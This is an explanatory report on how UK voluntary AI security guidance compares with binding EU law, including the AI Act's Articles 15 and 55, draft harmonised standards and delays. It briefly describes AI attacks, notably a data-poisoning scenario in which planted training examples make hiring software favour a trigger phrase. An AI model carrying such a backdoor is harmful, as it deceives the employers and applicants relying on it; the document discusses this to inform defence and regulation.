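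In Annex E of the call for views, DSIT gave two main reasons for not regulating yet. The government needed to understand the evidence better, and it wanted to build international agreement on basic requirements first. DSIT said it would keep regulation under consideration, and it expected that the most powerful AI systems would eventually need their own narrowly targeted binding rules. It rejected a certification scheme for now on similar grounds, and added that industry should lead any such scheme.

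The point about evidence had some merit. A risk assessment for DSIT had identified 22 attacks on AI systems, but most were demonstrations by researchers and only a few had happened in real life. Legislators would have had to estimate the benefits of a law with little data on actual harm. But by Cameron's reasoning about retrofitting, waiting until many attacks have occurred is risky.

The argument about international agreement is weaker now than it was in 2024, when agencies from 18 countries had endorsed general advice but there was no common list of requirements. By the end of 2025 such a list existed, and national standards organisations had voted for it. This largely meets one of the government's conditions, at least in Europe, though it does not settle whether Britain should legislate.

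The loose wording would cause trouble if Parliament made the code law as written. For example, developers have to put "proportionate protections" in place for confidential training data. While the code is voluntary, each company can decide what is proportionate. If it were law, a regulator would have to decide when a company had done too little, and companies would want to know where that line was before they risked a fine.

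### Certification, procurement and use

Some respondents suggested putting pressure on companies without a new law, by creating a certification scheme so that companies could prove they followed the code, and by promoting the code through government purchasing. In January 2025 DSIT replied that it was talking to the certification industry and working with colleagues on procurement, but it did not commit to either proposal. It had also studied the market and found that a significant number of firms offered security services matching parts of the code. This suggests that companies could buy help, but it does not show how many had done so.

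The code could also spread through contracts between companies. Under provision 2.7, anyone who works with an external provider has to investigate it and "should" make sure that it follows the code too. Sotiropoulos advises the company with the chatbot to ask its cloud and model suppliers for evidence. A large customer, such as a bank or a government department, might well get an answer, but a small firm that depends on a model from one of the largest AI companies has much less bargaining power. If a small organisation gets no evidence, Sotiropoulos suggests that it read the supplier's documentation and write down what it finds.

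DSIT said in 2024 that it intended to monitor how many organisations took up the code and how well it worked, partly to help decide whether regulation was needed. The findings matter a good deal to the government's position because it had given a lack of evidence as a reason for not regulating.

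## Do binding laws do what the guidelines could not?

Binding law adds the compulsion that Hughes found lacking in the guidelines in 2023, when he contrasted their "should" with the EU's "must". Under the EU AI Act, a company that neglects the security of certain AI systems can be fined heavily. But the Act's security duties are worded almost as generally as the guidelines and cover far fewer systems, and most will not apply until December 2027 or later. Britain has no comparable law for AI, though it has one for internet-connected devices.

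### Fewer systems, but stronger duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two main provisions on security. Article 15 covers "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those used for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring, education or running the electricity supply, and those in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and toys. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products.

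The duties fall mainly on the provider, which the Act defines much as the guidelines do. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, the duties apply to providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based. A British developer with European customers may therefore be legally required to do what the British government only recommends.

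The guidelines cover even an ordinary customer service chatbot, but Article 15 usually would not, because such a chatbot would not usually count as high-risk. The Act also does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes. The altered stop sign that the BBC described in 2023 falls largely outside Article 15 too, because EU lawmakers put cars, trains and aircraft on a separate list. The European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under other laws for AI safety components in those products. In July 2026 lawmakers moved industrial machinery onto the same list, as the law firm Cooley explains.

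For the systems it does cover, the Act deals with a weakness in the guidelines, which leave companies dependent on what suppliers choose to disclose. Article 25 requires the supplier and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. People who publish free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. This largely meets Resilient Cyber's objection about open-source maintainers.

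### Data poisoning under Article 15

The full wording is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. High-risk systems must have an "appropriate level" of cyber security throughout their life and withstand attempts by outsiders to change how they behave. The article names five dangers specific to AI:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a ready-made component used in training
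- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model itself

Providers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" such attacks, but only "where appropriate".

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Somebody slips false examples into the training data, and the software starts to favour anyone whose application contains a certain phrase. If the company had followed the guidelines, it would have recorded where the data came from, monitored the software's behaviour and kept an earlier version to go back to. But the guidelines are voluntary, so it would have broken no rule by doing none of this.

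Once Article 15 applies, the company will need measures for each step from prevention to recovery, or a good argument that a step was not appropriate in its case. It will also have to keep technical documentation and declare that the software complies with the Act. An authority can ask for this documentation and any logs the company controls. The maximum fine for breaking a provider's obligations is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €300,000.

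However, for hiring and nearly all the other listed uses, nobody outside the company has to check the software before it goes on sale. Providers assess their own systems, a procedure the Act calls "internal control". Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition in public places, need an independent assessor unless they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or specifications written by the Commission. AI in regulated products goes through whatever assessment the product already needs, which for some products involves an outside body. The Act creates records that an authority can inspect later, which is more than the guidelines do, but for most listed uses it relies on the provider's own judgement before sale.

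### "Appropriate" again

Article 15 qualifies the security duty three times with "appropriate", a word the guidelines also use heavily. It does not indicate how thoroughly a provider should inspect its training data or how many poisoned examples a system should withstand. The Commission must encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but that provision does not explicitly mention cyber security.

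On some points the guidelines are more precise than the law. For example, an engineer can follow the advice to publish a hash of a model file without legal advice. But some of the Act's other provisions are just as concrete. Organisations using a high-risk system must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, whereas DSIT removed fixed time limits from the UK code.

The main difference is that under the Act an authority can disagree with a company about what is appropriate and penalise it, and a court can settle the dispute. Over time these decisions might clarify what "appropriate" means, but the first companies will have to comply without them.

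*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examined how hard it would be to put Articles 15 and 55 into practice, given recent research on machine learning. It was meant partly to inform the standards and to narrow the gap between legal terms and the terms researchers use. That gap matters for poisoning because a law can require a system to be resilient without specifying what an engineer needs to know, including which attack it must withstand, how strong the attacker is and how much accuracy it may lose.

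### The missing standard

The EU's solution is to leave the detail to harmonised standards. These are technical standards that the EU cites in its Official Journal, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. Providers don't have to use them, but those that don't must show by other means that their systems are secure enough. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission has asked for standards, including cyber security. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, took on the work.

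CEN-CENELEC's cyber security draft, prEN 18282, appeared in May 2026 under the title *Artificial intelligence*. Judging by its contents list, it seems much more practical than Article 15. The part on data poisoning has separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. Detection means looking for signs of an attack in the data or in the system's behaviour, while control means limiting the damage over time so that the system can keep running. A later clause covers tests of how well a system resists poisoning, and another covers acceptance criteria for the tests. This is close to what Thacker and Gharibi wanted from the guidelines.

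The draft also defines data poisoning more broadly than Article 15, which refers to the training data. CEN-CENELEC's definition includes data that a system consults while running. The hiring software might be trained on clean data but look up a company's past job descriptions when it ranks applicants, and somebody could tamper with those descriptions.

But the draft lets providers use another measure if a technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as they justify it in their documentation. That is sensible, because some defences are immature and will not suit every system, but it also gives a careless provider an excuse. The draft leaves out conventional security, such as protecting the servers on which a model runs, and refers readers to existing standards, while the guidelines cover both conventional and AI-specific security in 20 pages.

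Providers cannot yet rely on the draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards institute's entry for it, gave 15 July 2026 as the deadline for public comments. CEN and CENELEC had decided in October 2025 to speed up work on AI standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a positive response at this stage can skip the final vote, in which case any comments have to wait for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, providers will get a standard sooner, but possibly with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

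CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286, a standard on quality management, in the summer of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes it as the first European standard developed to support the Act. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It touches on cyber security, but it mainly concerns how a company organises its work and cannot replace a test of whether a system resists poisoning. EN 304 223, the standard based on the UK code, is also finished, but following it does not give a provider a presumption of compliance with Article 15.

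If the standards take too long, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, which have much the same legal effect.

### Delays to the high-risk rules

Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them. Systems with a listed sensitive use now have until 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

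The late standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. The European Parliament and Council's regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), states that delays to the standards and to national supervision had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It was reasonable not to threaten companies with fines before telling them what would count as compliance. But the delay also shows that making the rules compulsory did not solve the problem of vagueness, because the EU still needed the details before it could comfortably enforce them.

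A system put on the market before the rules apply will be covered only if its design later changes significantly. Cooley points out that the provider can even keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but a private employer could go on using hiring software from 2027 for years without Article 15 ever applying to it. This is hard to reconcile with Cameron's warning about the early internet.

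Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, advised companies not to treat the postponement as a reason to wait, because documentation and risk management take a long time to set up. Companies that take this advice may improve their security before the deadline, so a future legal duty can have an effect that purely voluntary guidelines cannot.

### The most capable models

The duties on general-purpose models were not postponed and have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

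The strictest duties are for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, though the provider can contest this. Under Article 55, its provider has to do four things:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it in tests
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
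- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on

If a provider breaks these rules intentionally or negligently, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The guidelines also recommend security testing, but they do not require incident reports.

Article 55 does not mention data poisoning, and "adequate" is no clearer than "appropriate". But the EU has a code of practice to supply the missing detail. It covers physical security and insider threats, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that providers are to protect their models against theft and unauthorised access or release throughout the models' life. Providers do not have to sign the code, but one that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission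 that it complies in another adequate way.

The EU and the UK both have a voluntary code on AI security, but the EU code has more force because a legal duty backs it. A developer that ignores the UK code does not have to explain why.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

A second EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, covers some AI products that Article 15 does not. It sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which include connected devices and software. It can therefore apply to a smart speaker or an AI app installed on a laptop, even if the product is not high-risk. Under the text adopted in 2024, most of the duties apply from 11 December 2027.

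EU law is making it compulsory for manufacturers to provide automatic security updates by default where applicable. The guidelines include a very similar measure, which DSIT dropped from the UK code.

The two EU laws also overlap. If a high-risk AI system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements, it also counts as meeting Article 15's, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. This should spare manufacturers from proving the same thing twice. The Parliament and Council repeated the rule in the 2026 amendments to make it easier to find.

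### Britain's precedent with connected devices

Britain has already turned one voluntary security code into law, the 2018 code for connected devices that Cameron praised in Singapore. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022, and its requirements took effect on 29 April 2024. They apply to products such as smart televisions, baby monitors and speakers, including ones with an AI assistant. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

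The government at first made only three of the code's 13 points compulsory and left the vaguer advice voluntary. Manufacturers may not use universal default passwords, and they must publish a way for people to report security flaws and state how long the product will receive security updates. An inspector can check all three requirements fairly easily.

AI security has so far followed a similar path, from a code to an ETSI standard. If ministers wanted to legislate, they could also start with the few provisions that are easy to check, such as the requirement to publish a policy on reporting vulnerabilities. That would avoid many of the arguments that Article 15 is likely to cause over the word "appropriate". But it would do little about data poisoning, for which there is no rule as simple as a ban on default passwords.

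Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, said in May 2024 that the market does not reward companies for making secure products, a point both sides of the debate could use. His remark supports Hughes's argument about commercial pressure, and it carries more weight because it came from within the NCSC only six months after the guidelines were published.

But Whitehouse also said that law lags behind technology, and the AI Act is an example. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Article 15 does not name prompt injection, which Thacker thought even the guidelines had neglected, although its wording about inputs that cause a model to make a mistake is probably broad enough to cover many such attacks. The draft standard prEN 18282 defines prompt injection and includes a clause on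 threats to generative AI. This is a good argument for keeping the law general and putting details in standards that are easier to revise, but the approach works only if the standards arrive on time.

### No British AI law yet

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the British government introduced in November 2025 and MPs debated at second reading in January 2026, would not fill the gap. As introduced, it would strengthen the security duties of organisations that run essential services and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. An AI company that operates a large data centre might be covered, for example. But the bill has no equivalent of Article 15, so it would not require the maker of the hiring software to guard against data poisoning.

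In July 2024 the government said it would seek to put legal requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models, but it has still not introduced a separate AI bill. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI. His office's statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), set out plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on matters including human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks.

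Burnham indicated that such principles should come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. DSIT had given a similar reason in 2024 for not yet regulating AI security. For connected devices, the law took effect about five and a half years after the code. At the same pace, the UK code for AI would become binding around mid-2030.
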